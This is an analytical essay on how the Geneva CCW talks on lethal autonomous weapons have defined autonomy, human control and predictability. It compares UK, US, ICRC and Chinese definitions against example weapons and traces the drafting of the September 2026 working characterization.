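# Defining autonomy and human control in arms negotiations, and the lessons for frontier AI rules

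## The Geneva talks and the words in dispute

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that can select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether such weapons need their own rules. They have spent much of that time on vocabulary: what makes a weapon autonomous, what it means for a person to control it, and how predictable its behaviour has to be. They agreed on a working definition in September 2026, but in November they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. People who draft rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a similar difficulty when they specify how capable a model must be before a rule applies to it, or how much human oversight is enough.

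### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or hit soldiers and civilians alike. States adopted it on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. The United Nations' official treaty record, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, lists 128 parties.

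The convention is mostly procedure. Its rules on weapons are in five attached protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after fighting. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, according to a note for governments by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict. The protocols are narrow, and a few words can determine what they cover. According to a summary by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the laser protocol bans laser weapons "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness", so it does not cover a laser range-finder that happens to blind a soldier.

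Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose a new protocol on a kind of weapon that the existing ones do not cover. If a majority of the parties agrees, including at least eighteen states, the UN calls a conference open to all states. A protocol from that conference enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that consent. More usually, the parties work through their own meetings, above all the review conferences they hold about every five years. They give a group of experts a mandate to negotiate, then adopt the text it produces.

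On either route the parties work by consensus. A text passes only if no delegation objects, so a single government can stop a protocol, a mandate to negotiate one, or even the agenda. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the November 2026 conference and kept the word "negotiate" out of the outcome on the last night, although a clear majority had backed negotiations earlier in the week.

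A government that dislikes a protocol can stay out of it. By withholding consensus, it also stops other states from adopting the protocol within the CCW and avoids the pressure that the new rule would put on states outside it. The case for consensus is that a treaty without the main military powers would mostly bind states that do not build the weapons. Singapore made this argument at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to a machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The counter-example is the treaties on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), which states that had lost patience with the CCW negotiated elsewhere. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined them.

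### Three duties that already apply

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, covers every weapon, and nobody in the talks argues that autonomous weapons are outside the law. Participants rely on three IHL duties.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, so an artillery crew may shell an enemy gun position but not the market next to it. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the commander expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander may not, for example, flatten a full apartment block to destroy one truck parked outside. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as waiting until the workers have left a munitions factory before bombing it.

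All three call for judgement about a particular place at a particular time, and they fall on people. The chair of the 2020 talks listed among the possible points of consensus that IHL places its obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, not on machines. Since a weapon can neither follow nor break the law, the open question is what the people who launch it must know and be able to do to follow the law themselves.

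### From the first mandate to November 2026

The formal record starts in 2013, when the parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's running chronology, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Three such meetings followed, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The participants did not share a vocabulary. A footnote in a United Nations collection of expert papers from around the end of this period warns that there is no agreed definition and that each contributor uses their own.

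In December 2016 the parties replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Every party may take part, and other states, international organisations and campaign groups may attend. Its official subject is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. At its first session the group concluded that IHL applies fully to such weapons and that states remain responsible for what they deploy.

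The group's first lasting product was a set of guiding principles, ten of which it agreed in 2018. *Convergence* (2019), a survey of European positions by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, highlights two of them, that IHL continues to apply and that humans must keep responsibility because accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2019 the group added an eleventh, on human-machine interaction, and the parties endorsed all eleven that year. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and the GGE* (2025), a slide deck from the Belgian group of ISMLLW, a military-law society, credits Belgium with the addition. The other principles call for a responsible chain of command, legal review of new weapons, safeguards against hacking and theft, and risk assessment during design. Under them, states should also consider how the technology might help them comply with the law, avoid describing machines as if they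 were human, protect civilian research, and treat the CCW as the right forum. The principles are not binding. They also do not define an autonomous weapon or set a standard for how much human involvement is enough, which helps to explain why every state could accept them.

Progress then stopped. The GGE finished its 2020 round in April 2021 without a substantive report, and it could not agree on recommendations in three more sessions that year. The December 2021 Review Conference told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" rather than opening negotiations (quoted in the GGE's next report, United Nations 2022).

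The talks finally progressed under a mandate from November 2023, which asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to other states, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". "Elements" are less than a draft treaty, an "instrument" could be a treaty or a declaration, and the last clause let both sides take part without giving up their position on which it should be. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador in the chair, then gave the group a single working document, the rolling text, which he revised between sessions from 2024 to 2026. Agreement on any paragraph stayed provisional. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

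After thirty days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The report contains the working definition, which the group calls a characterization, and paragraphs on IHL, on control and human judgement, on reducing risk and on accountability. In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted that the report omitted references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier version of the rolling text had included.

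The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding. The parties had also used "elaborate" in 2021, but for "possible measures" rather than an instrument.

### The two-tier approach and the camps

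Most governments now envision rules that follow a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and restrict how armed forces use the rest. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed an early version in a 2022 working paper. By early 2023, according to the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a broad range of countries accepted the idea of banning weapons that do not allow sufficient human control and requiring human control over the others.

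States can agree on a two-tier structure and still disagree about where the boundary between the tiers lies. A state that thinks existing law is enough can limit the first tier to weapons that nobody could use lawfully anyway, so that the prohibition clarifies the law without adding new restrictions, while a state that wants new law can add whole categories, such as weapons that target people. Delegations also disagreed about whether the September report kept the two tiers. France and Spain said it did, Cuba listed the approach as missing, and Brazil said the language on prohibitions had been diluted.

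The largest camp wants a binding treaty, preferably as a sixth CCW protocol. Jurist names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as its leading group in November. They argue that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind, and Austria adds that without common rules each country will apply its own interpretation. The camp's size depends on how support is defined. In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. In November it counted 98, in an announcement titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a looser test.

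The United States and Russia are the most prominent opponents of a treaty mandate, though their positions differ. The United States prefers voluntary norms. At the September meeting it praised the new definition and asked for more work on how existing law applies, with states exchanging information about their own practice. It had taken a similar approach in 2022, when it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in proposing principles and good practices, according to the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will. Russia told the same meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for any new restriction, that these weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should decide what form human control takes. India also wanted the group to keep deliberating, and warned against stigmatising the technology.

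Some states fall between these positions, preferring a particular legal form but not insisting on it. France said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations, then offered to work on any version that could find consensus. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mixture of binding and political commitments, and Norway takes much the same view. Singapore calls a binding instrument the gold standard but thinks a premature one would not meet that standard. China's position is less clear. It welcomed the report, spoke in favour of developing rules within the convention, and asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

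The ICRC and the campaign groups attend as observers, so they can argue but cannot block decisions. The ICRC wants a protocol banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict. In an August 2026 working paper, it also asked states to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not bridges or houses that become targets because of how the enemy uses them. Stop Killer Robots also wants a treaty banning systems that target people, and criticised the November mandate for delaying one.

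### One weapon and three words

Suppose a commander wants to destroy the radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. The commander's unit launches a small armed drone with orders to search an area twenty kilometres square for two hours. The drone carries a target profile, a stored description of the signal that this type of radar gives off. When its sensor picks up a matching signal, the drone dives on the source and explodes, without anyone first looking at that particular radar.

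On one reading, the drone is autonomous because it determined which radar to hit and when, with no person involved at that moment. On another, it is automatic because it applied a fixed rule that people wrote, as a thermostat does. A third view is that the commander selected the target by choosing the profile and the area, and the drone only found it. The ISMLLW slides list a further question from the talks, whether such a system should be able to redefine its own mission while under way. Under a definition of "autonomous" that requires this ability, the drone would not qualify.

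People disagree about "control" in the same way. The commander set the area, the time limit and the kind of target, and many officers would call that control. Others would want an operator to follow the flight and be able to call it off. Under a stricter definition, a person must approve each strike, which the drone as described does not allow.

Whether the drone is "predictable" depends on what one is trying to predict. The engineers can say with some confidence that it will dive on a signal that matches its profile, and they can test this. But the commander does not know which radar it will hit, or where in the four hundred square kilometres that radar will be. If the enemy has parked a radar beside a clinic, the drone will behave exactly as designed and the result may still be one that nobody foresaw. All three legal duties are then in question. Hitting an airport radar with a similar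 signal would raise a problem of distinction, the danger to patients in the clinic one of proportionality, and the lack of any way to call off the dive one of precautions.

A treaty banning autonomous weapons that operate without human control would outlaw this drone if "autonomous" means that no person picks the individual target and "control" means that a person approves each strike. The same wording would permit the drone if setting the area, the time and the profile counts as control.

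## Choosing what the word "autonomous" should measure

Whether the radar-hunting drone counts as autonomous depends on what the word measures. Before 2024, governments and the ICRC proposed four measures: how sophisticated the machine is, how much a person takes part in operating it, which steps of an attack it performs alone, and whether it has certain dangerous traits. Delegations used "autonomous" for all four. In 2017 a Chinese delegate remarked that some people were talking about unicorns and others about zebras and donkeys. Pytlak (2018) recalled the remark in *Still in pursuit of the unizonk* in April 2018, when a small group of states still held that autonomous weapons did not exist.

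### How sophisticated the machine is

The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine paper *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) set the most demanding test for autonomy. Under its definitions, an automated system follows rules that people wrote in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and what it perceives to choose among several courses of action, without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity will be predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

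In its commentary, the ministry set an even higher standard. Autonomous systems "will, in effect, be self-aware", it wrote, and must understand a situation as well as a human does. No unmanned aircraft in service or in development met that standard, and the radar drone would fall far short of it. The ministry expected people to describe increasingly complex systems as autonomous, but told its readers to keep calling them automated as long as they followed rules and lacked human-level understanding. An aircraft could complete a whole mission from take-off to landing without human intervention and still be only "fully automated".

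There is a reasonable case for such a test, because it reserves the word for machines that do something new. A homing missile that follows a heat source has not taken over anybody's decision in an interesting sense, and the moral and legal questions about delegating a decision arguably start only when the machine has a decision to make. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman gave this some support at the 2016 Geneva meeting, arguing in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016) that a machine needs situational awareness before it can lawfully act on its own, since distinction depends on it.

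But Suchman's argument also shows why sophistication is a poor boundary for a rule. If a machine must understand its surroundings to attack lawfully by itself, the worrying machines are those that attack by themselves without understanding, and the British test excludes all of them. The test is also hard to apply because there is no agreed way to measure understanding. Two engineers could inspect a drone that uses a language model to turn a general order into a plan, and disagree about whether it understood the order.

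The definition suited the British government. Ministers could say of autonomous weapons that "we have no plans to develop or acquire such weapons", and the ministry could keep that pledge without cancelling anything because the weapons, as defined, did not exist. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons policy, pointed out that the pledge could look progressive without limiting the country's freedom to build weapons with increasing autonomy.

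In April 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI called the government's definition "clearly out of step" with the rest of the world and gave the government eight months to change it, as Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reports. The government replied that the GGE had not agreed on a definition either, according to the response reproduced by Parallel Parliament. According to Article 36, a ministry concept note from the same year kept the official definition but said that in technical settings even simple mechanical devices might count as autonomous, and that the word was more useful for describing "a relative capability to accomplish a task". Article 36 welcomed this flexibility and advised against rushing to a new definition. It wanted the government to say what human control an attack needs.

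The ministry eventually dropped the old test without adopting another. Its newer policy uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". A witness quoted the phrase to a later Lords committee, in evidence published by the UK Parliament. The witness thought the government had been uncomfortable with the term "autonomous weapons systems" and welcomed the new phrase as something to work with. The committee still told the government in December 2023 to adopt an operational definition, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*, and Computer Weekly described the government as reluctant to do so. The new phrase at least describes weapons that exist, but as long as it is not a definition, the ministry can decide case by case which weapons it applies to.

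### In, on and out of the loop

A drafter can define autonomy by the person's role rather than by the machine's features. Military writers commonly distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks, and nobody is in a position to intervene.

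The American rules use nearly the same categories under other names. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select targets and engage them "without further intervention by a human operator" once someone has activated it. To engage a target is to use force against it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, which corresponds to a human in the loop. A human-supervised weapon, with its operator on the loop, counts as autonomous even though the operator can override it. The 2023 reissue of the directive omits "human" before "operator", but the meaning did not change because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the directive defines an operator as a person.

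Another revision matters more for the radar drone. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) explains the term "specific target group", which the 2012 version did not. Its examples are a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, and it adds that a type of target, such as a model of tank, does not qualify. If a commander orders a drone to hit any radar of a certain type, then under the US definition the commander has not selected the target and the drone is autonomous. The argument that the commander chose the target by choosing the profile therefore fails.

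This definition covers weapons that armed forces already own. It counts a ship's defensive gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles as autonomous, even if a sailor is standing by to switch it off. The directive excludes mines, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Excluding mines suggests that the definition might otherwise cover them, since an armed mine also attacks without further intervention.

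The Pentagon could adopt such a broad definition because it places few restrictions on the weapons it covers. The directive requires three senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but it does not prohibit them, and it exempts the most common kinds from this review. Supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks need no senior approval if they fire at equipment and not people. The 2023 version extends this exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The United States thus had a definition that described its own arsenal accurately and a review procedure that it controlled and could rewrite. In Geneva it offered the definition but opposed new law.

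Measuring the human role fits the law, which already places its duties on people. But the categories often describe how a weapon is used rather than the weapon itself. The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous when crews follow procedures that make it likely that the missile's seeker will find only the targets they chose. The same missile would be autonomous if the crew fired it into an area where they merely expected to find a target, and an inspector could not tell the difference from the hardware. Supervision is also a loose term, because a supervisor can exercise control only with enough time and information to intervene.

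At the 2016 meeting, Richard Moyes of Article 36 gave the human role more weight by proposing to define the weapons as those "with elements of autonomy operating without meaningful human control". Acheson (2016), in *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons*, thought this could greatly simplify the debate. The definition matches what campaigners object to, but it also includes the disputed standard, so nobody can say which weapons are covered until states agree on what control requires.

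### Why engineers' scales gave no legal line

Three positions are a coarse measure, and engineers often prefer finer scales. Carmakers grade driving automation from 0 to 5. MCDC's *Policy Guidance*, from a multinational military research programme, describes autonomy in weapons as a matter of "varying levels of oversight by a human controller". A scale seems a natural basis for rules, since safeguards could become stricter as the level rises. China's 2022 paper similarly asked for regulation suited to different degrees of autonomous capability.

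Delegations discussed this idea in April 2018 and agreed that autonomy is a spectrum and that it would be hard to say exactly where on it autonomy becomes a problem, according to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018). An engineer can use a gradual scale to describe a system without setting a threshold, but a lawyer needs a threshold to separate permitted weapons from prohibited ones. The engineering gives no reason to treat any one step on the scale as more important than the steps next to it.

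A single score for a whole machine also mixes functions that the law treats very differently. Delegations observed that some highly autonomous machines have no autonomy in targeting, while some semi-autonomous machines have a great deal. For example, a surveillance drone that navigates by itself for days but never selects a target would score higher than a gun fixed to a wall that selects its own targets, although the gun is the one that raises the legal question.

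Even a correct score for the targeting function would not determine whether an attack was lawful. The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) compares a stationary missile-defence system, which performs one task for a limited time in uncluttered surroundings, with a mobile weapon that searches a wide and crowded area for several kinds of target. Both select and attack targets without a person, but the effects of the first are far easier to foresee. The ICRC therefore recommended studying the human's role in targeting rather than taking a "purely technical focus" on levels of autonomy. The chair's 2018 summary likewise concluded that technical criteria could serve only as a reference point, partly because the technology was changing quickly.

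Some weapons also change their level of autonomy during use. Delegations discussed systems that normally follow rules but can switch to an autonomous mode, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive requires senior approval for weapons with both kinds of mode unless an exemption applies. For these weapons, the level is a setting that an operator or a software update can change after legal review.

### Which functions the machine performs alone

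The ICRC looked only at autonomy in the steps that lead to the use of force, not at the machine's general abilities. *Autonomous weapons* (2014), an ICRC statement to the first Geneva meeting, called these steps the "critical functions" and listed them as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. By 2016 the ICRC defined an autonomous weapon as "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target, and attacking includes using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it.

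This definition resembles the American one without the exclusions and exemptions. It applies whether or not the weapon learns or runs on modern AI, and however sophisticated its navigation is. The ICRC gave examples that were already in service: defences against missiles, rockets and mortars, "active protection" systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at a vehicle, and some missiles and torpedoes that choose a target after launch. It singled out loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, and torpedoes that wait in capsules under water for long periods. The radar drone is a loitering munition, so it falls within the definition. Sentry guns on borders apparently did not in 2016, because a remote operator still had to start each attack.

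The ICRC deliberately covered existing weapons so that drafters could ask why most people accept a ship's missile defence and use the answer to judge newer systems. It found that users of such defences restrict the task, the kind of target, the area and the time, and can switch the system off. A definition limited to weapons that do not yet exist would have excluded this evidence. The ICRC also rejected the distinction between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons on which the British test relied. It reported that many experts saw no clear technical difference between the two, and that both raised the same legal and ethical questions.

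The functional definition also came closest to being a shared one. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology that most states at the UN used some form of it or of the American wording. In 2016 Switzerland proposed a broader definition that included any weapon that carries out tasks governed by IHL "in partial or full replacement of a human in the use of force". The Swiss delegation thought it was too early to separate acceptable from unacceptable systems and wanted to consider the full range first.

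States that own such weapons had reason for concern, because a treaty banning everything in the ICRC's category would take away their ships' missile defences. In 2018 some delegations insisted that the talks were not about existing weapons, while others replied that the systems under discussion already existed. The ICRC tried to reassure the states that own such weapons in another statement to the talks, *Autonomous weapons*, which calls its definition an "umbrella term" for framing discussion. A weapon could meet the definition and still be lawful. This reassures governments only if they trust that a later rule will not prohibit the whole category, and in a negotiation they have little reason to rely on that.

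Some delegations thought the list of functions was too short and wanted to add learning and adaptation. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) argues that designers can add autonomous capabilities to almost any system, so autonomous weapons are not a class of weapon. It proposes that governments list and assess the capabilities one by one, and uses facial recognition for targeting as a worked example. It also warns that software which only advises a human may increase civilian deaths and yet fall outside every definition of an autonomous weapon. These are good reasons not to expect one definition to cover every military use of AI, but weaker reasons to give up the functional definition in a weapons treaty, since selecting and attacking targets are themselves capabilities that a drafter can name.

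### Whether the machine has harmful traits

China tried to define autonomous weapons by the features that would make them intolerable. Its April 2018 position paper listed five characteristics. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) quotes and analyses them. First, the weapon is lethal. Second, it is autonomous, meaning that no human intervenes or exercises control "during the entire process of executing a task". Third, nobody can terminate it once it has started. Fourth, it is indiscriminate, killing and maiming "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". Fifth, it evolves, learning from its environment until its abilities exceed what humans expected.

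A weapon must have every trait on the list to meet the definition. Kania noted that a highly autonomous weapon would fall outside it if the weapon involved even limited human participation, could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, or had a mechanism for shutting it down. Any competent army would want at least one of these features. Kania thought the Chinese armed forces had particular reason to, because their command culture prizes centralised control. The fourth trait is also an odd test for new law, because the duty of distinction already forbids attacks that disregard who the target is.

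A few days after submitting the paper, China told the GGE that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked the delegation what this covered and learned that China would ban use but not development or production. On the same day, Kania reports, the Chinese air force published details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms. Kania also found that the Chinese military's dictionary defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" much more broadly, as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania suggests that Beijing wanted to put pressure on democracies while keeping its own options open. This is an inference about motive, but the limits of the proposed ban are clear from its wording either way.

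China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists the same traits as the basic characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it says states should prohibit. China had previously used them to define all autonomous weapons. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but remain under human control, comply with IHL, and allow people to suspend them at any time. States would regulate these according to their own circumstances. This was an improvement because it acknowledged that highly autonomous weapons can be acceptable and that they need rules.

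Some weapons, however, fit neither category. The radar drone fails the test for acceptable weapons because it cannot be called off once it dives, but it also lacks two of the unacceptable traits, since it attacks only radar signals and does not learn. In its paper, China says the list of traits is not exhaustive and invites more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, but it does not say what should happen to weapons that fit neither category, which are the ones governments disagree about.

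### What a narrow definition buys

The table applies the four wordings to three weapons. The British note was about unmanned aircraft, so its entries for the gun and the mine are inferred by analogy.

| Weapon | UK Ministry of Defence, 2011 | US Department of Defense, 2023 | ICRC, 2016 | People's Republic of China, 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone that searches an area for one type of radar | Automated | Autonomous; needs senior approval | Autonomous | Neither acceptable nor unacceptable |
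| Ship's gun against missiles, with a sailor able to stop it | Automated | Autonomous; exempt from senior approval | Autonomous | Acceptable |
| Anti-personnel mine with no means of switching it off | Automated | Outside the directive | Fits the wording | Four of the five unacceptable traits, but does not learn |

None of these weapons is autonomous under the British definition or unacceptable under the Chinese one. A government that adopts either definition can renounce autonomous weapons, or call for a ban on them, and keep all its existing weapons. Acheson complained in 2016 that some states seemed to want to "define away" autonomous weapons while pursuing technology that fitted the ordinary idea of such a weapon.

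China defended a narrow definition on practical grounds. Its 2022 paper argues that much of the technology also has civilian uses, and that a broader discussion would raise more concerns and disagreements and make any outcome harder to reach. China also argued that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defences. Its model was the CCW's narrow protocol on blinding lasers. On this view, a narrow ban that the major powers join is worth more than a broad one they refuse, and it establishes that some machines are unacceptable before anyone has built them.

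The record before 2024 gives this argument little support, although it is a serious one and has extra weight in a forum that works by consensus. If covering nothing were enough to make a ban acceptable, Britain should have been among the easiest states to persuade. In April 2018, however, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed the United Kingdom with France, Israel, Russia and the United States as explicitly rejecting any move to negotiate new law. A government may reasonably expect that other states will not accept its private definition in a treaty, or that they will widen a narrow ban later. The comparison with lasers is also incomplete, because that protocol covered a weapon that engineers could build and armies might have wanted, whereas a machine that nobody can stop and that kills regardless of target has no obvious buyer.

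Some delegations argued in 2018 that the choice of policy should determine the definition. A drafter who plans to ban everything the definition covers has to keep it narrow, while one who follows the two-tier approach can define the whole field broadly and settle which weapons are unacceptable when writing the prohibition. The rolling text of 2024 to 2026 defines the weapons by their functions. By September 2025, according to Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, delegations broadly agreed that the definition should mention selecting and engaging targets, but had not agreed on whether it should also mention identifying them.

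## Drafting a definition and testing it on real weapons

"Identify" was one of several words the group was still debating in its last week. The definition it adopted on 4 September 2026, in paragraph 25 of its final report, is a forty-word phrase followed by three sub-paragraphs. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, quotes it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Under this definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system is one or more weapons combined with "technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a manner that "results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

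Sub-paragraph (a) separates weapons that select their own targets from those aimed at targets a person has chosen. Sub-paragraph (b) keeps a lethal weapon in the definition even when a particular attack kills nobody, and (c) leaves the paragraph open to later revision. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, repeatedly stressed that this was only a "working characterization", which made it easier to accept. Ireland told the final session that a watertight text, "if it even exists", was out of reach in the time left. Before the session, the ICRC (2026) had called the draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

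The group took almost two years to draft its definition. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists six full or partial versions of the rolling text between November 2024 and September 2025, and UNODA (2026) lists two more, followed by two drafts of the final report. The table compares four stages of the opening sentence. The December wording comes from the GGE on LAWS text. Sari quotes the June wording in *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy. The August wording comes from the United Nations' (2026) speech-recognition transcripts of the debates. The UN does not treat these transcripts as official records, and quotations from them may differ slightly from what delegates said.

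| Date | How the parts belong together | Death in the opening sentence | What the system does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination" | Only in the name, "lethal" | "can identify, select, and engage" |
| 5 June 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components" | Only in the name | "can identify, select, and engage" |
| 31 August 2026 | Components that "operate together" | "with lethal force" | "to identify, select and engage" |
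| 4 September 2026 | Components "operating together" | "results in loss of life" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging" |

### Identify, select and engage

The group dropped "identify" in May 2025, leaving "select and engage", and restored it that December. Because "and" joins the verbs, a weapon meets the definition only if it performs every listed function without a person, so each extra verb gives its owner another way to show that the weapon falls outside the definition. A government could argue, for example, that the engineers who compiled the radar drone's target profile had already identified its target.

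Joining the functions with "or" has the opposite effect, because a weapon would need only one of them to count as autonomous. A missile that steers itself to a target chosen by a pilot would then qualify, because it carries out the engagement alone. The group considered both wordings, and the adopted text uses "and".

Sari argued a few days before the final session that the group should drop "identify" again. The three-verb list assumes that identifying and selecting are separate jobs, each done entirely by a person or entirely by a machine. In military practice, selection is spread over several stages, each of which narrows the choice. In NATO's targeting cycle, political guidance first sets the kinds of targets that planners may consider. Analysts then find candidates, describe them, test the intelligence behind them and check that they are lawful, and planners rank the ones that pass.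 Just before the strike, the operators confirm that the object they are about to strike is the one that was approved.

Identifying a target is also divided between people and the machine, so the question of who identified it has no single answer. A 2025 background paper by the chair distinguished identification before a weapon is activated from identification afterwards. Even with a highly autonomous weapon, people choose the category of target, build the profile and decide how close a match has to be. The machine then compares what its sensors detect with that profile.

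Sari thought separating the verbs with "or" would not help. If a machine identifies and engages targets but people make all the selection decisions, it is attacking targets that people chose in advance, which the draft already excluded. If people identify each object, including the final confirmation, and the machine selects among them, the outcome is practically the same. Sari preferred "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification. On that reading, a token human contribution to one function would not take a weapon outside the definition. Sari also relied on the legal duty to verify targets, which applies to the particular object under attack.

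The argument is sound, but the first sentence of sub-paragraph (a) limits the harm of keeping "identify" by closing the most obvious loophole. A system still meets the definition if a person "designs, programs, or otherwise determines a set of potential targets" or their characteristics. The drone therefore still meets it even though engineers stored the radar signal.

A manufacturer could still escape the definition in a less obvious way, by requiring an operator to click to confirm that each detected object is a vehicle before the software decides which vehicles to attack. Because the system could not run without the click, it would arguably be incapable of identifying targets alone, however little thought the operator gave to each click. That argument would be much weaker under a definition based on "select and engage", since the software still chooses among the vehicles.

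### Capability or purpose

Drafters also had to choose whether the definition should depend on what a system can do or what it is designed to do. The June text used "can", and India proposed replacing it with "designed to". On 31 August the chair offered a version in which the components "operate together to identify" a target, where "to" can be read either way. Israel and Greece wanted to keep this wording, and Israel said that "to" ties the components more clearly to the functions that make the system autonomous. The United Kingdom asked to restore "can", and Germany, Japan, Norway, Canada, Belgium and South Africa agreed, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September.

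A test of purpose has some merit, because designers know what they set out to build, whereas nobody can list everything that flexible software might do. A definition based on capability can also cover equipment that its owner never intends to use autonomously. Czechia similarly did not want the definition to cover air defences, or the systems that protect vehicles from incoming projectiles, simply because of their technical architecture. It asked the group to look at what people and machines each do in a particular operation.

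But outsiders cannot easily check a weapon's purpose, because the evidence is in the files of a ministry and a manufacturer. A government that wanted to keep a weapon outside the rules could tailor its description of the weapon's purpose. Ireland called "designed to" a loophole, and Mexico said that a reference to design would exclude a whole range of autonomous weapons. A purpose test also works badly for weapons with more than one mode. A navy could say that it designed a missile to be fired at targets chosen by its crews, and that the mode in which the missile finds its own targets is only a reserve. A capability test would still cover the missile because it has that mode.

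When a revised draft of the report went out on 3 September, the chair held back paragraph 25, telling delegations that "we are still doing some thinking on that" (United Nations, 2026). The wording that emerged was "is capable of". In a formal meeting on 4 September, before the adoption, the chair put on record the group's understanding that these words govern everything after them, including the manner of engagement (United Nations, 2026). On that understanding, what a system was built for and what it mainly does make no difference to whether it meets the definition. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms but did not adopt them.

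When the chair invited comments, Türkiye did not contest this reading, but it recorded its view that the paragraph is descriptive and does not prejudge future understandings. A chair's statement is not part of the adopted text, and governments that prefer "designed to" can propose it again in later negotiations. But they will find it hard to argue that the present wording already implies a test of purpose, because the record shows that the group passed over "designed to".

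### Whether the weapon has to be able to kill

The word "lethal" entered the talks with the group's mandate, and it has no clear legal function. IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death, and it also protects their property. Denmark pointed out that the rules on weapons contain no criterion of lethality. Norway added that the mandate names lethal autonomous weapons without defining them, so the group could decide how much weight to give the word. The December draft kept "lethal" in the name but limited its effect in sub-paragraph (b), under which a weapon that could be used merely to injure people or destroy objects was not excluded for that reason.

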